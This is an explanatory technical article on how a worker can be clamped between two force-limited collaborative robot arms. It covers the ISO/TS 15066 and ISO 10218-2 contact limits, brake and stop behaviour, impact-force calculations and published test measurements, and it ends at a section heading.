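# Clamping of a person between two force-limited robots

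## How do the standards distinguish a bump from a clamp?

Some factories run robot arms beside people without a fence. The safety rules for these arms let them touch a person if the force and pressure stay below set limits. The limits are higher for a short bump than for a lasting squeeze, because a person who is bumped can move away. When a person is clamped between two robots, the second robot keeps them from moving away. This can happen even if each robot keeps to its own settings.

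Suppose a worker reaches onto a bench with a robot arm on either side, and the left arm nudges the palm of her hand. If the space behind her hand is clear, the nudge pushes the hand aside and the contact ends in a moment. If the right arm has stopped a few centimeters behind her knuckles, the left arm pushes her hand against it and keeps pressing. The left arm moves no faster in the second case, but a different limit applies to the contact, and for a hand that limit is half as high.

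### Power and force limiting

Only power and force limiting permits such a touch. It is one of four methods for shared workspaces in the International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification that engineers usually call ISO/TS 15066. In the other three, the robot stands still while the person is near, the person leads the arm by hand, or the robot slows and stops to keep its distance. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) describe power and force limiting as the only one of the four that accounts for physical contact.

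DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the functions a robot normally needs to keep contact force and pressure within the limits. The control system has to monitor speed, position, and either torque or force. Speed matters because an arm takes some time to react and must be moving slowly enough to stop in time. Monitoring position lets the integrator (the party that builds the robot into a working installation) keep the arm away from heads and necks. Padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers lower the load on the person, but the inertia of a heavy workpiece normally takes force and pressure over the limits. All of these measures concern the robot and whatever it carries, and none detects what is behind the person.

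### From specification to standard

ISO's committee, with members from 24 countries, began work on the specification in 2010, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016). DGUV's research institute, IFA, had drawn up requirements for workplaces with such robots and compiled them in a recommendation. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes that recommendation as the forerunner of the specification. ISO published the specification in February 2016 to supplement its two existing standards on industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 for the robot itself and ISO 10218-2 for the installation around it.

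A technical specification ranks below a full standard. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots describes this one as "not quite ready for primetime". She explains that such a document is voluntary and has the technical consensus of its committee, and that ISO expects to turn it into a standard before long.

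In February 2025, the second edition of ISO 10218-2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), absorbed most of the requirements of the 2016 specification. The contact limits are now in its Annex M, which has the same title as the old annex. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits did not change, which is a little surprising because ISO had noted in the 2016 text that it expected the values to evolve. A figure from the 2016 table therefore still holds under the 2025 edition.

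Both annexes are labeled "informative", so they offer guidance but impose no requirements by themselves. European firms still have a reason to follow the standard. Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, reports in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the European Union listed the European versions of both parts as harmonized standards on September 7, 2026. A manufacturer that applies these standards can now presume that its machine meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

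### Two kinds of contact

The 2016 text defines transient contact as contact in which the body part "is not clamped and can recoil or retract" from the moving robot. In quasi-static contact, the body part "can be clamped" between the moving robot and "another fixed or moving part of the robot cell". Engineers call a load quasi-static when it changes so slowly that motion hardly matters. Nelson Shea describes transient contact as a bump or a knock, and quasi-static contact as a squeeze on a trapped hand. ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for the CRB 15000 robot arm reprints both definitions word for word.

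ISO's definition of quasi-static contact appears to cover the two-robot case because it includes clamping against a fixed "or moving" part of the robot cell. A robot cell is one or more robots together with their tools, workpieces, machines and safeguards, so a second arm in the same cell is a fixed part while it stands still and a moving part while it moves. On this reading, the hand between the two arms at the bench is in quasi-static contact in either case. The definition gives no example with two robots, so this is an inference from the wording, but a reasonable one.

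A contact counts as quasi-static if the body part *can* be clamped, so the category depends on what the layout makes possible and not only on what happened on a given occasion. Neither definition includes duration. If an integrator treats the second robot as part of a neighboring cell, the definition of quasi-static contact, read literally, does not cover clamping between the two robots, although the hand is no safer. A separate clause of the 2016 specification, on trapping of the whole body, covers trapping against "other machines" regardless of which cell they belong to.

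The 2025 edition defines contact in clause 3.1.12. According to Umbreit's paraphrase, in quasi-static contact the person or body part is clamped and cannot escape, while in transient contact the robot only pushes the body part, which can escape. This matches the 2016 specification in substance, but the paraphrase leaves out what the person is clamped against, which is the part that matters for a second robot. The phrase about a fixed or moving part is safe to quote from the 2016 specification, but anyone who wants to rely on it under the 2025 standard should check clause 3.1.12 first.

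### Force, pressure and half a second

Each region of the body has a limit on force, in newtons, and a limit on peak pressure, in newtons per square centimeter. DGUV prints the table of values that ISO adopted, which gives the quasi-static limits and a multiplier for transient contact. The transient figures below are the quasi-static limits times that multiplier, and the pressure ranges cover the different measuring points within a region.

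| Body region | Force, quasi-static | Force, transient | Peak pressure, quasi-static | Peak pressure, transient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 380–600 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160–210 N/cm² | 320–420 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no allowance | 110–130 N/cm² | no allowance |
| Face | 65 N | no allowance | 110 N/cm² | no allowance |

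A force of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 420 N is about the weight of 43. The pressure values mark the onset of pain in test subjects, and the force values come from a review of the literature on injury. For a short bump, the force and pressure values double for every region in the table from the neck down, but not for the skull, forehead and face. DGUV wants the layout to rule out contact with the head. Where that is not fully possible, it wants contact reduced to a minimum and the remaining contact measured.

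A contact fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. The shape of the pressing object mostly determines which it reaches first. On the palm, the quasi-static limits are 140 N and 260 N/cm². A flat surface that presses evenly on one square centimeter reaches the force limit first, when the pressure is only 140 N/cm². A surface of a third of a square centimeter reaches the pressure limit first, at about 87 N. DGUV notes that in clamps, the edges of tools and workpieces usually make pressure the deciding value. The force limit covers broad or padded surfaces, which can feel soft on the skin but still overload the deeper tissue or knock a person over.

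Once a clamped hand has come to rest between the arms, the second arm also presses on its back as hard as the first presses on its palm. The back of the hand tolerates only 190 to 200 N/cm², compared with 260 N/cm² for the palm. A rounded left arm therefore does little to protect the hand if the right arm holds a gripper with a narrow edge.

The definitions distinguish a bump (transient contact) from a clamp (quasi-static contact) by whether the person can get away. The limits also depend on how long the contact lasts. Zanella and colleagues classify contact shorter than half a second as transient and give allowable values for it that are at least twice the quasi-static ones, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. The factor of two is a cautious round figure. DGUV explains that the underlying studies indicated multipliers of two or more, mostly more, and that research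 to determine them precisely was still in preparation in 2017.

Testing whether the person can escape and testing how long contact lasts usually give the same result, since a hand that is free to move will be clear of the robot well within half a second. Zanella and colleagues describe a typical collision as a brief impact followed by sustained contact. The sustained contact can be a push, in which the person gives way, or a crush, in which the person cannot. The two tests give different results when a push lasts longer than half a second without clamping the person, or when the robot reverses quickly enough to end a clamp sooner. Which limit applies to such a short clamp is disputed.

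DGUV's measurement instructions show that the higher allowance for a bump depends heavily on the person's ability to dodge. For a clamp, the tester evaluates the force that persists, and any extra peaks must stay below the short-term limit. For a bump in free space, the tester evaluates only the maximum force because, according to DGUV, the person's "dodge reaction" makes a lasting force unlikely. If a second robot stands where the person would have dodged to, the person is exposed to a lasting force that a test of the bump alone does not measure.

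The calculation that turns a force limit into a speed limit rests on much the same assumption. The specification models a collision as two masses, one for the robot and one for the body part, connected by a spring that represents the tissue. Both masses are free to move, so part of the robot's energy goes into pushing the person away instead of loading the tissue. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification has no separate version of this model for a clamped person. It changes the permitted force between the two kinds of contact but keeps the same masses. For the thighs, knees and lower legs, it does use the mass of the whole body, on the ground that a person standing on a leg cannot pull it back. It makes no similar adjustment for an obstacle that keeps the person from moving away.

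### The limits apply to a contact

None of these numbers is a property of a robot. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the 2025 edition and states that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The application includes the workpieces, the program and the supporting machinery as well as the arm. In 2017, DGUV had similarly warned that the label "lightweight robot" does not by itself imply any safety characteristics. Nelson Shea gives the example of a weak, force-limited robot that handles a knife. The robot is harmless enough, but the application still needs a guard because the knife changes the surface that touches the person. A second robot also changes the application, because it affects what happens behind the person during contact.

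If the left arm at the bench presses on the worker's hand with 200 N, the force is 80 N under the table's transient limit when the hand can move away, but 60 N over the quasi-static limit when the right arm stops the hand and the force persists. Similarly, a 300 N push on her back is 120 N below the transient limit if she can step forward, but 90 N above the quasi-static limit if another robot is against her chest. The chest exceeds its limit by even more, since its quasi-static limit is 140 N. These examples hold the force constant for simplicity, but the force in a real clamp may change.

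Whether a contact is acceptable depends on what is behind the person at that moment as well as on the left robot arm's force and speed settings, so ISO's 2016 text has the integrator determine whether each contact would be transient or quasi-static. DGUV advises that clamps an integrator cannot prevent should involve only the arms and hands. Two robots holding a worker by the back at 200 N would go against this advice, even though they would satisfy the force limit for that region.

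## How can a second robot take the place of a wall?

A wall behind a person stops them from moving back when a robot presses on them, and it pushes back with equal force. A second robot can do both, but it also moves, so a gap that was wide when the integrator measured it may be narrow seconds later. Whether the second robot holds its position depends on the state of its motors and brakes when the person's hand or back touches it. The relevant manuals and studies describe one robot at a time, so this account of clamping between two robots is a deduction from them and from basic mechanics.

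### From a nudge to a clamp

In the earlier example of the worker at the bench, the left arm moves toward her palm while the right arm stands still a few centimeters behind her knuckles.

1. The left arm touches her palm. The force rises briefly while the arm sets her hand in motion.
2. Her hand recoils, or travels along in front of the arm. Little resists it, so the force stays low.
3. The back of her hand meets the right arm.
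4. The recoil ends. The left arm is still moving and starts to compress the hand.
5. The force persists until one of the arms gives way or backs off, or until she pulls her hand out sideways.

*Safe robot compliance strategies in potential human clamping situations* (Hirt, 2018) describes the same turning point for a single, slow-moving robot, where the force can rise to harmful levels once the person can no longer yield.

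Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, classify a contact as unconstrained or constrained only by whether the body part can recoil, regardless of how long the contact lasts. The contact at the bench is unconstrained until her hand meets the right arm and constrained from then on, so an integrator who classifies it by its first moment will pick the wrong type.

The change can come very early. The first half second of contact is the impact phase, and the rest is the holding phase. At 0.25 m/s, a hand that stays in front of the left arm travels 12.5 cm during the impact phase. If the gap behind her hand is only 5 cm, it closes after 0.2 seconds, less than halfway through that phase. This speed is modest, and Universal Robots' *UR7e User Manual* (2026) gives it as the initial limit on tool speed while someone is programming the robot. At 0.5 m/s, the hand would travel 25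 cm in half a second.

Three details can make the gap close sooner than calculated. A light object that bounces off a much heavier one can leave at up to twice the heavier one's speed, so her hand may move ahead of the left arm, though soft tissue absorbs some of the energy and keeps the speed below that limit. The right arm may also be approaching, and two arms moving at 0.25 m/s each close the gap at 0.5 m/s. Finally, her hand takes up part of the gap, so if the arms are 8 cm apart and her hand is 3 cm thick, it has 5 cm to travel.

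A wider gap helps only if the left arm stops before closing it. A hand that moves freely offers little resistance, so a robot that reacts only to force may not react until the hand is already against the right arm.

### Pressing force and withstanding force

The force limit in a robot's settings caps how hard the robot presses. The UR7e manual defines it as "the force exerted by the robot" at the tool and the elbow. The safety system continuously calculates the torque each joint may produce, and the joints stay within it. Universal Robots' *UR5 /CB3 Benutzerhandbuch*, for an older model, also refers to the "external clamping force exerted by the robot".

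A robot's force limit bounds how hard the robot can push, but not how hard something can push against it before it gives way. Similarly, a parked car does not push anyone, but it will not move when a person is pushed against it.

Both arms press equally hard on a clamped hand at rest, so the two robots' force limits do not add together. The force rises until the left arm is pressing as hard as it can or the right arm gives way. If the left arm can press with 200 N, the hand feels about 50 N when the right arm gives way at 50 N, and 200 N when the right arm can withstand 700 N. The right arm's force limit might be 50 N in both cases. Lowering that limit reduces how hard the right arm presses when it moves, but does not make it give way more easily when it is standing with its brakes on.

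It is hard to find out how much force a braked arm withstands, because manufacturers mostly describe it in words, in their instructions for moving an arm by hand when the power is off. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* tells the user to push or pull the arm "hard". A friction clutch in each joint brake then lets the joint turn. Rainbow Robotics' *User Safety* asks for a firm push or pull. Elibot's *Resuming from the state of emergency* specifies at least 700 N and warns that this may damage the joints.

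That force, about the weight of 71 kilograms, is five times the quasi-static limit for the hand or chest (140 N), more than three times the limit for the back (210 N), and two and a half times even the transient limit for the hand. A brake like this will not slip in time to protect anyone, because the left arm would exceed every limit in the table long before the right arm moved.

The 700 N figure comes from one manufacturer, Elibot, and is an instruction to users rather than a measurement of the brakes. A brake resists torque, so the force needed to overcome it depends on where the arm is pushed. Turning a joint takes twice as much force halfway between the joint and the tool as it does at the tool, and a push through the joint's axis will not turn it at all. Smaller arms may slip at much lower forces, but to give way at the hand's quasi-static limit, an arm would have to slip at 140 N,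 a fifth of Elibot's figure.

Franka Emika's handbook for its Panda arm (2018) describes bolts that lock all seven joints when the power goes off. If a person is severely crushed or cannot breathe, the company tells users to push or pull the arm away by hand at once, so it evidently expects people to be able to overcome the bolts. In less urgent cases, users can insert an unlocking tool at three of the joints or unscrew the arm from its base, though a worker with one hand in the clamp would struggle to do either alone.

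Releasing the brakes can make the clamping worse. ABB's *Emergency release of the robot's arm*, written for a conventional industrial robot, warns rescuers to check first that the weight of the arm will not increase the pressure on the trapped person. If the person's hand is under the robot's arm, the brake may be holding up weight that would otherwise rest on the hand.

### Five states of the second robot

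The right arm was standing still in the example, but it could be doing several other things when the hand arrives. The entries in this table are deductions from the mechanics and the manuals, not results of tests with two robots.

| State of the second robot | While the first robot keeps pressing | Once the first robot has stopped against the person |
|---|---|---|
| Braked | The clamp forms and tightens until the first robot can press no harder | The clamp stays closed, and the person has to overcome a brake |
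| Holding position under power | The clamp forms and tightens, and a heavy load may make the brakes engage | The clamp stays closed |
| Yielding to touch | A light clamp may form, which tightens if the robot stops yielding | The person can push the clamp open |
| Retreating from the person | The clamp opens if the robot retreats faster than the first one follows | The clamp opens |
| Advancing on the person | The clamp forms sooner and tightens from both sides | The clamp tightens until the second robot can press no harder |

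The most doubtful entry is the robot that holds its position under power. Universal Robots uses three stop categories from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the arm to rest and then removes power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the drives on. After a category 2 stop, the arm looks just like a braked one, but its motors are holding it in place.

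The manuals suggest that such an arm may start to give way when the load exceeds its force limit, but will not move far. When a UR7e exceeds a safety limit, Universal Robots specifies a stop that removes drive power, so the brakes hold the arm. Franka Emika's arm behaves similarly. During what the company calls a monitored stop, the joints are unlocked, but the safety system locks them mechanically if it detects unexpected movement. A hand pushed hard against either arm could therefore cause the brakes to engage, which is worse for the person than if the arm had stayed powered. Elibot describes nearly the opposite behavior, in which its powered, stationary arm may move along with a knock that exceeds a safety threshold. An integrator therefore has to check this behavior for each model.

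A robot must sense touch to yield to it. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that force control needs external force sensors and that torque control needs joint torques to be sensed or estimated. Even a robot with good sensors resists the initial impact because its motors add inertia at the joints. The motors turn much faster than the joints, and Hirt explains that the inertia they add grows with the square of the gear ratio. This added inertia often exceeds that of the arm's own structure.

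A robot may also yield for only a short distance. The *IROS2022 collision experiment data* from the Technical University of Munich include tests of several reflexes for a robot that has hit something. In one, the robot gives way until it is more than 2 cm from the point of contact and then stops. That may well be enough when a single robot has bumped into someone. But if the right arm at the bench is acting as the wall and moves back by 2 cm, the left arm would cover that distance in 0.08 seconds at 0.25 m/s.

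Retreating is better, but it takes time and the robot has to move in the right direction. In another of the Munich reflexes, the robot stops and then retracts after 100 milliseconds. During that pause, the left arm would advance another 2.5 cm if nothing held it back. The right arm could retreat the wrong way if it was moving away from the worker when the left arm pushed her hand into it from behind. Reversing along its path would then bring it back toward her hand and close the clamp. The Munich reflex should avoid this mistake because it bases the retraction on the external torques the robot has measured, but a simpler reflex might not.

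If both arms advance, the clamping force can reach the higher of their two limits. If the left arm is limited to 120 N and the right arm to 200 N, they can squeeze a hand with 200 N when the left arm's brakes hold, even though the left arm never presses with more than 120 N.

### When stopping causes the clamp

Robots normally stop on unexpected contact, which works well for a single robot in open space. When a person's hand is between two robot arms, stopping the left arm prevents a clamp only if the hand still has room behind it. If the left arm stops after the hand has reached the right arm, the hand is stuck between two stationary robots.

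In *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction*, Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021) treat collisions and clamping as the two major hazards of contact with robots. They argue that the current certification process does not, in general, guarantee safe behavior, because nobody can predict all the risks of an unstructured environment. A second robot with its own program is a fair example of such a risk.

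Their analysis also helps explain how a stop can leave a person clamped. It concerns robots under impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if a spring connected it to the position it is supposed to reach. The danger in a collision comes from the arm's motion, but in a clamp the arm is hardly moving and the danger comes from the energy stored in the spring. Lachner's *Energy-aware robot control in physical human-robot interaction* (2022) explains that if the arm stays still while the commanded motion continues, the stored energy and the clamping force both increase.

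If the spring stiffness is 1,000 N/m, a figure chosen only for illustration, each centimeter between the arm and its target adds 10 N. If the hand blocks the left arm while the target keeps moving at 0.25 m/s, the force reaches 140 N after 0.56 seconds, although nothing visible has moved. If a stop then freezes the target, the force stops rising, but the spring is still stretched and the arm keeps pressing with 140 N. Had the program continued, the target might have come back a second later and released the hand. Lachner and colleagues propose capping the energy so that the arm stays compliant in contact, and they report experiments that support the method. The claim that a stop can keep a hand clamped between two robots is an inference from their analysis, though a short one.

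Brakes can have the same effect without power, because they fix the joints while the tissue is still compressed. Franka Emika warns that its arm sinks slightly when the brake bolts catch, mostly at the joints that carry weight, which would put extra pressure on a hand underneath the arm.

The emergency stop doesn't open the gap between the arms either. A colleague who sees the worker's hand caught there will probably hit the red button. On the UR7e this brings the arm to rest and removes drive power, and on Franka Emika's arm it locks all seven joints. If one button serves both robots, the hand ends up between two braked arms. Hitting the button is still the right reaction when an arm is pressing harder and harder.

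Many robots do more than stop after a collision, although sources differ on how many. Kirschner and colleagues write that almost all collaborative robots now have a built-in collision response, and that the robot usually backs away. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, including Kirschner, write that collision reflexes in industry have not progressed beyond basic stopping. The UR7e manual suggests how both can be true. After a stop at the force limit, the robot's standard controller makes the arm "back-off" to where it was before it exceeded the limit, but the manual says this movement is not part of the safety function. The arm may well back away in a demonstration, but an integrator cannot rely on that as they rely on the stop.

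Backing off this far may not free the person, because it returns the arm to a position where the force was just within the limit. If the integrator set that limit at 250 N for a short bump to the hand, the remaining force could be well above the 140 N limit that applies to clamping.

### From factory benches to mobile robots

The simplest case is two fixed arms. Their bases don't move, so an integrator can work out where their reaches overlap, and usually only hands and forearms enter that space. Franka Emika's list of crushing hazards includes crushing "between robot/end effector and robot/end effector", where the end effector is the gripper or tool. The phrase could mean two robots or two parts of the same robot, but either reading covers two arms at a bench.

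The two arms of one robot can clamp a person just as two separate arms can. A shared controller may track the positions of both arms and have a function that keeps them from hitting each other. This function is a weak safeguard against clamping because the arms can squeeze a hand while still a few centimeters apart, without coming close enough to trigger it. With a larger robot, a person's chest or back can fit between the arms, and the robot's body may block the way out in front.

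Mobile robots can clamp a standing person anywhere on their route, so nobody can measure the gap in advance. The resistance comes from the wheels as well as the joints. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 100 kg robot with locked wheels slides only under a push of about 490 N, more than twice the quasi-static limit for the back. A 20 kg robot on the same floor slides at 98 N. These figures are rough, because a tall robot may tip before it slides and a wet floor would lower both forces.

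In the fourth form, two robots carry one object with a person between them. A rigid load keeps the grippers a fixed distance apart while both hold on, but they can move closer if the load bends or a grip slips. If the robots are mobile, their bases can still approach each other beneath the load as their arms fold. The load also makes the gap harder to open, because a robot that would normally back away from a touch cannot do so alone without dragging the other robot along or dropping its end.

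### Why neither robot need register a fault

Suppose the integrator has set the left arm's force limit at 200 N, which is acceptable for a short bump to the hand. The arm pushes the worker's hand against the right arm and keeps pressing with 180 N. That is 40 N too much for a clamped hand but 20 N below the setting, so the force limit does not trigger a stop. The left arm's safety system cannot detect that the contact has changed from a bump to clamping.

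The right arm detects even less that is abnormal. It is stationary where its program left it, in a permitted position. If its brakes are on and its power is off, its motors do not resist the load at all. If it is holding position under power, its motors must produce more torque than usual, but perhaps no more than they would to hold a heavy workpiece.

The UR7e manual lists 21 numbered safety functions. Some monitor quantities such as the robot's own joint positions, speed, force, momentum and stopping distance, and others exchange signals with other equipment. The robot can signal, for example, that it is moving or that it has stopped. A neighboring robot could receive that signal if the integrator connects the two, but a robot is also normally stopped while it waits for its next part, so the signal does not indicate that someone's hand is pressed against the arm.

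Franka Emika's 2018 handbook lists collision detection and force monitoring among the arm's features, but does not classify them as safety functions and tells users not to rely on them. Even a robot that detects an unusual load may therefore have no certified way to respond to it.

Testing one robot at a time will not reveal the problem either. The UR7e manual tells users to test all functions and the robot program separately, which helps find faults in each. But both arms at the bench could pass, because the space behind the hand might be empty during each test. The manual also calls for the integrator to assess the risks of the complete robot system, and only an assessment at that level considers the left arm's push together with the right arm's brakes.

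## How much force does the person feel, and which limit applies?

Suppose the left arm at the bench moves at 0.25 m/s. If the space behind the worker's hand is clear, the arm hits her hand with a peak force of about 52 N. If the right arm is braked and already touching the back of her hand, the peak is about 226 N. If the right arm is also advancing at 0.25 m/s, the peak is about 319 N. These forces are calculated with the impact model in the 2016 specification. Measurements on single robots show that a real clamp can produce up to twice the calculated force, so the figures are better for comparing these situations than for approving any one of them.

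### From speed to force

In the specification's model of two masses joined by a spring, the peak force is

F = v√(μk)

where v is the speed at which they approach each other, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective mass of the robot (m_r) with that of the body part (m_h):

1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

The reduced mass is smaller than the lighter of the two masses, so a light body part that is free to move keeps the force low, however heavy the robot is.

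Zanella and colleagues derive the formula from the conservation of momentum and energy. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both move at the same speed, which must be m_r·v/(m_r + m_h) for momentum to be conserved. At that instant, their combined kinetic energy is ½μv² less than the robot's kinetic energy before contact. That energy is now in the spring, and a spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for F gives the formula.

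The derivation stops at the moment of greatest compression, so the peak force is the same whether or not the body part bounces off afterwards. The specification assumes that the body part doesn't bounce, which Zanella and colleagues consider unrealistic and unnecessary. The bounce matters when a second robot is nearby, because it sends the hand toward the next contact.

For the robot's effective mass, the specification uses a simple rule:

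m_r = M/2 + m_L

M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L is the mass of the load it carries. Kirschner and colleagues obtain an effective mass of 10.87 kg for the UR10e, a mid-sized arm from Universal Robots. The specification gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so the reduced mass of the hand and robot is 0.57 kg. At 0.25 m/s, the peak force is 0.25 × √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 52 N.

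The left arm has about 0.34 joules of kinetic energy, and only a twentieth of it goes into compressing the hand. The hand moves off ahead of the arm, which loses about 5% of its speed. If another arm then stops the hand, the left arm hits it again almost as fast as it did the first time. A test that records only the first contact would show 52 N and miss the second, where most of the danger lies.

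### A hand that cannot move

For clamping, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body part as infinitely heavy. The term 1/m_h then becomes zero, so the reduced mass equals the robot's effective mass and the tissue absorbs all of the arm's kinetic energy. The peak force is 0.25 × √(10.87 × 75,000), or about 226 N, which is 4.4 times the peak force on the free hand. Clamping multiplies the peak force by √(1 + m_r/m_h), so the increase is largest when the robot is heavy and the body part is light.

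The specification keeps the free masses in the formula even for a clamped hand, which is a serious mistake. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N and a free hand of 0.6 kg, the formula gives a permitted speed of about 0.68 m/s. If the hand can't move, the same model predicts about 610 N at that speed, more than four times the limit.

Zanella and colleagues compared the speeds permitted for a Franka Emika Panda arm, in many postures, when the body part it hits can recoil and when it cannot. For a hand that is free to recoil, the permitted speed averages 2.2 m/s. For an immovable hand under the quasi-static limits, it falls to 26% of that. For the back and shoulders, it falls only to 49%, and most of that drop comes from halving the limit. They conclude that the standard's approach may underestimate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

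### Two arms closing on one hand

A braked arm is equivalent to a table in this model, because neither moves. If the second arm can move, the model needs a small extension. A hand is so light compared with the arms that it can be modelled as a spring with no mass. The two masses in the formula are then those of the robots, and v is the speed at which they approach each other. For two arms of 10.87 kg each, the reduced mass is 5.44 kg, half the mass of one arm.

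The speeds in this table are rounded down. In the last row, they apply to each arm.

| Behind the hand | Peak force at 0.25 m/s | Highest speed under 280 N | Highest speed under 140 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear space | 52 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| A second arm at rest but free to drift | 160 N | 0.43 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| A table or a braked second arm | 226 N | 0.31 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| A second arm approaching at the same speed | 319 N | 0.21 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

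An integrator who applies the transient limit of 280 N could approve a speed of 0.25 m/s for an arm that can clamp a person against a table, because the force would be 54 N below the limit. If two arms clamp the person while both move at that same speed, the force exceeds the limit by 39 N.

Two equal arms approaching each other produce 1.41 times the force of one arm against a table. Doubling the closing speed would double the force if the right arm were immovable, but the left arm pushes it back, which reduces the force on the hand. A much heavier right arm would hardly give way, and the force would approach 451 N.

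The arm that drifts freely is an idealized case, so 160 N is an optimistic figure for most arms that are merely standing still.

The calculation rests on several other assumptions:

- The motors neither push nor brake during the impact. Against a braked arm, the calculated force peaks after only 19 milliseconds, but a real controller may drive the arm forward for longer than that.
- The arm has the same effective mass in every posture. Even the simple rule leaves room for disagreement: Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, put the moving mass of a UR10e at about 30 kg. That makes its effective mass 15 kg, and the 226 N becomes 265 N.
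- The hand acts as a single spring of 75 N/mm from palm to back. If the tissue on each side had that stiffness by itself, the whole hand would be half as stiff and every clamping force in the table would fall by 29%. Two approaching arms would then produce 226 N, which is within the transient limit but still far above the quasi-static one.
- Both arms already touch the hand when the compression begins, they press along the same line, and no energy is lost to friction or damping.

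The stiffness is probably the least certain of these. DGUV has since commissioned new values based on tests on more than 100 people, and IFA publishes a conversion table because the stiffness of real tissue sometimes differs from that of the springs in measuring devices. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of the 2025 standard kept the half-mass rule, but recommends calculating the effective mass from the arm's posture instead.

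### Why the back is different

The specification gives the back an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 35 N/mm. With the same arm at 0.25 m/s, the calculated peak force is 137 N if the person is free to move and 154 N if they are clamped. Clamping raises the force by only 13% because a 40 kg torso hardly moves during the impact even when it is free to. Nearly four fifths of the arm's energy goes into the tissue of an unclamped person.

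The choice of limit has a far greater effect. When the contact counts as a clamp, the force limit for the back drops from 420 N to 210 N, and the highest permitted speed in the model from 0.76 m/s to 0.34 m/s. Clamping mainly halves the limit for a back, while for a hand it halves the limit and also multiplies the force.

The torso is heavier than both robot arms together, so the person should not be modelled as a weightless spring between the robots. If one arm hits the back while an equal one hits the chest, the two impulses roughly cancel and the torso stays in place, so each arm loads its own side much as it would load an immovable body. With the chest stiffness of 25 N/mm that DGUV lists, this gives about 154 N on the back and 130 N on the chest. The chest is the weaker side, and is only 10 N below its quasi-static limit.

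### What single robots do in tests

Svarny and colleagues drove two robot arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force sensor fixed to a table. A spring and padding imitated the back of a hand. They took 934 measurements at speeds from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s and found that the peak force at a given speed could vary by more than 100% depending on where the arm was. The force was greatest when the arm was low and close to its base.

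They also fitted a formula to the measurements. For the UR10e at 0.25 m/s, it gives about 175 N at the far upper corner of the tested area and about 465 N at the near lower corner. The calculated 226 N lies between the two, so it is not unreasonable as an average. But moving the contact point by a few tens of centimeters can change the force more than replacing a braked second arm with an advancing one does in the model. An integrator therefore has to measure the force where the arms would meet the hand.

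Kirschner and colleagues tested the specification's formula more directly. For each of four commercial robots, they calculated the speed that should produce exactly the transient limit, 280 N for the hand and 420 N for the back. They then drove the robots into a fixed sensor at two positions, one near the center of the workspace and one farther out. Their table gives these forces for the calculation that treats the body part as immovable:

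| Robot | Listed speed | Hand, center | Hand, farther out | Back, center | Back, farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N | 257 N | 296 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N | 191 N | 147 N |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N | 289 N | 237 N |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N | 311 N | 246 N |

Five of the eight hand measurements exceed 280 N, and the highest is 427 N for the Techman arm. That is surprising because the team had no figures for the arm's moving parts, so they used its total mass and expected the formula to overestimate the force. According to the paper's text, the formula also underestimated the UR10e's force by more than 100 N, but the table shows an excess of only 36 N. The listed speeds are 8 to 10% lower than the printed formula gives, so the formula's error is slightly larger than it appears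 from the table.

The results for the back are harder to interpret, because the listed speeds don't fit the paper's conclusion. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the formula strongly overestimates these forces, since all eight measured forces are more than 100 N below 420 N. But the listed speeds are the same as for the hand, and the formula would permit a higher speed against an immovable back, about 0.68 m/s for the UR10e. At the listed speeds, it predicts about 175 N for each robot, and seven of the eight measured forces are higher. Unless the speeds are misprinted, the formula underestimates the force on the back too.

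With the free mass of the hand, the permitted speeds were at least 1.25 m/s. The team did not test the hand at these speeds because it expected forces above the 500 N its sensor could take. The equivalent tests for the back produced forces between 196 N and 444 N, and two robots slightly exceeded the 420 N limit at the central position. The speeds in that part of the table don't follow from the formula either.

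For the Franka Emika arm, the team could also calculate the effective mass from the posture. The calculation uses the direction of contact u, the arm's inertia matrix M, and the Jacobian J, which relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the tool:

1/m_r = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

The more accurate calculation gave a mass of 2.9 kg instead of 5.54 kg and permitted a speed of 0.55 m/s. At that speed, the arm hit the simulated hand with 413 N at the center and 347 N farther out. The more accurate mass made the prediction worse, apparently because the error in the simple rule's mass had offset something else that the model leaves out. One member of the team, Sami Haddadin, disclosed that he held shares in Franka Emika.

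### The motors keep pushing

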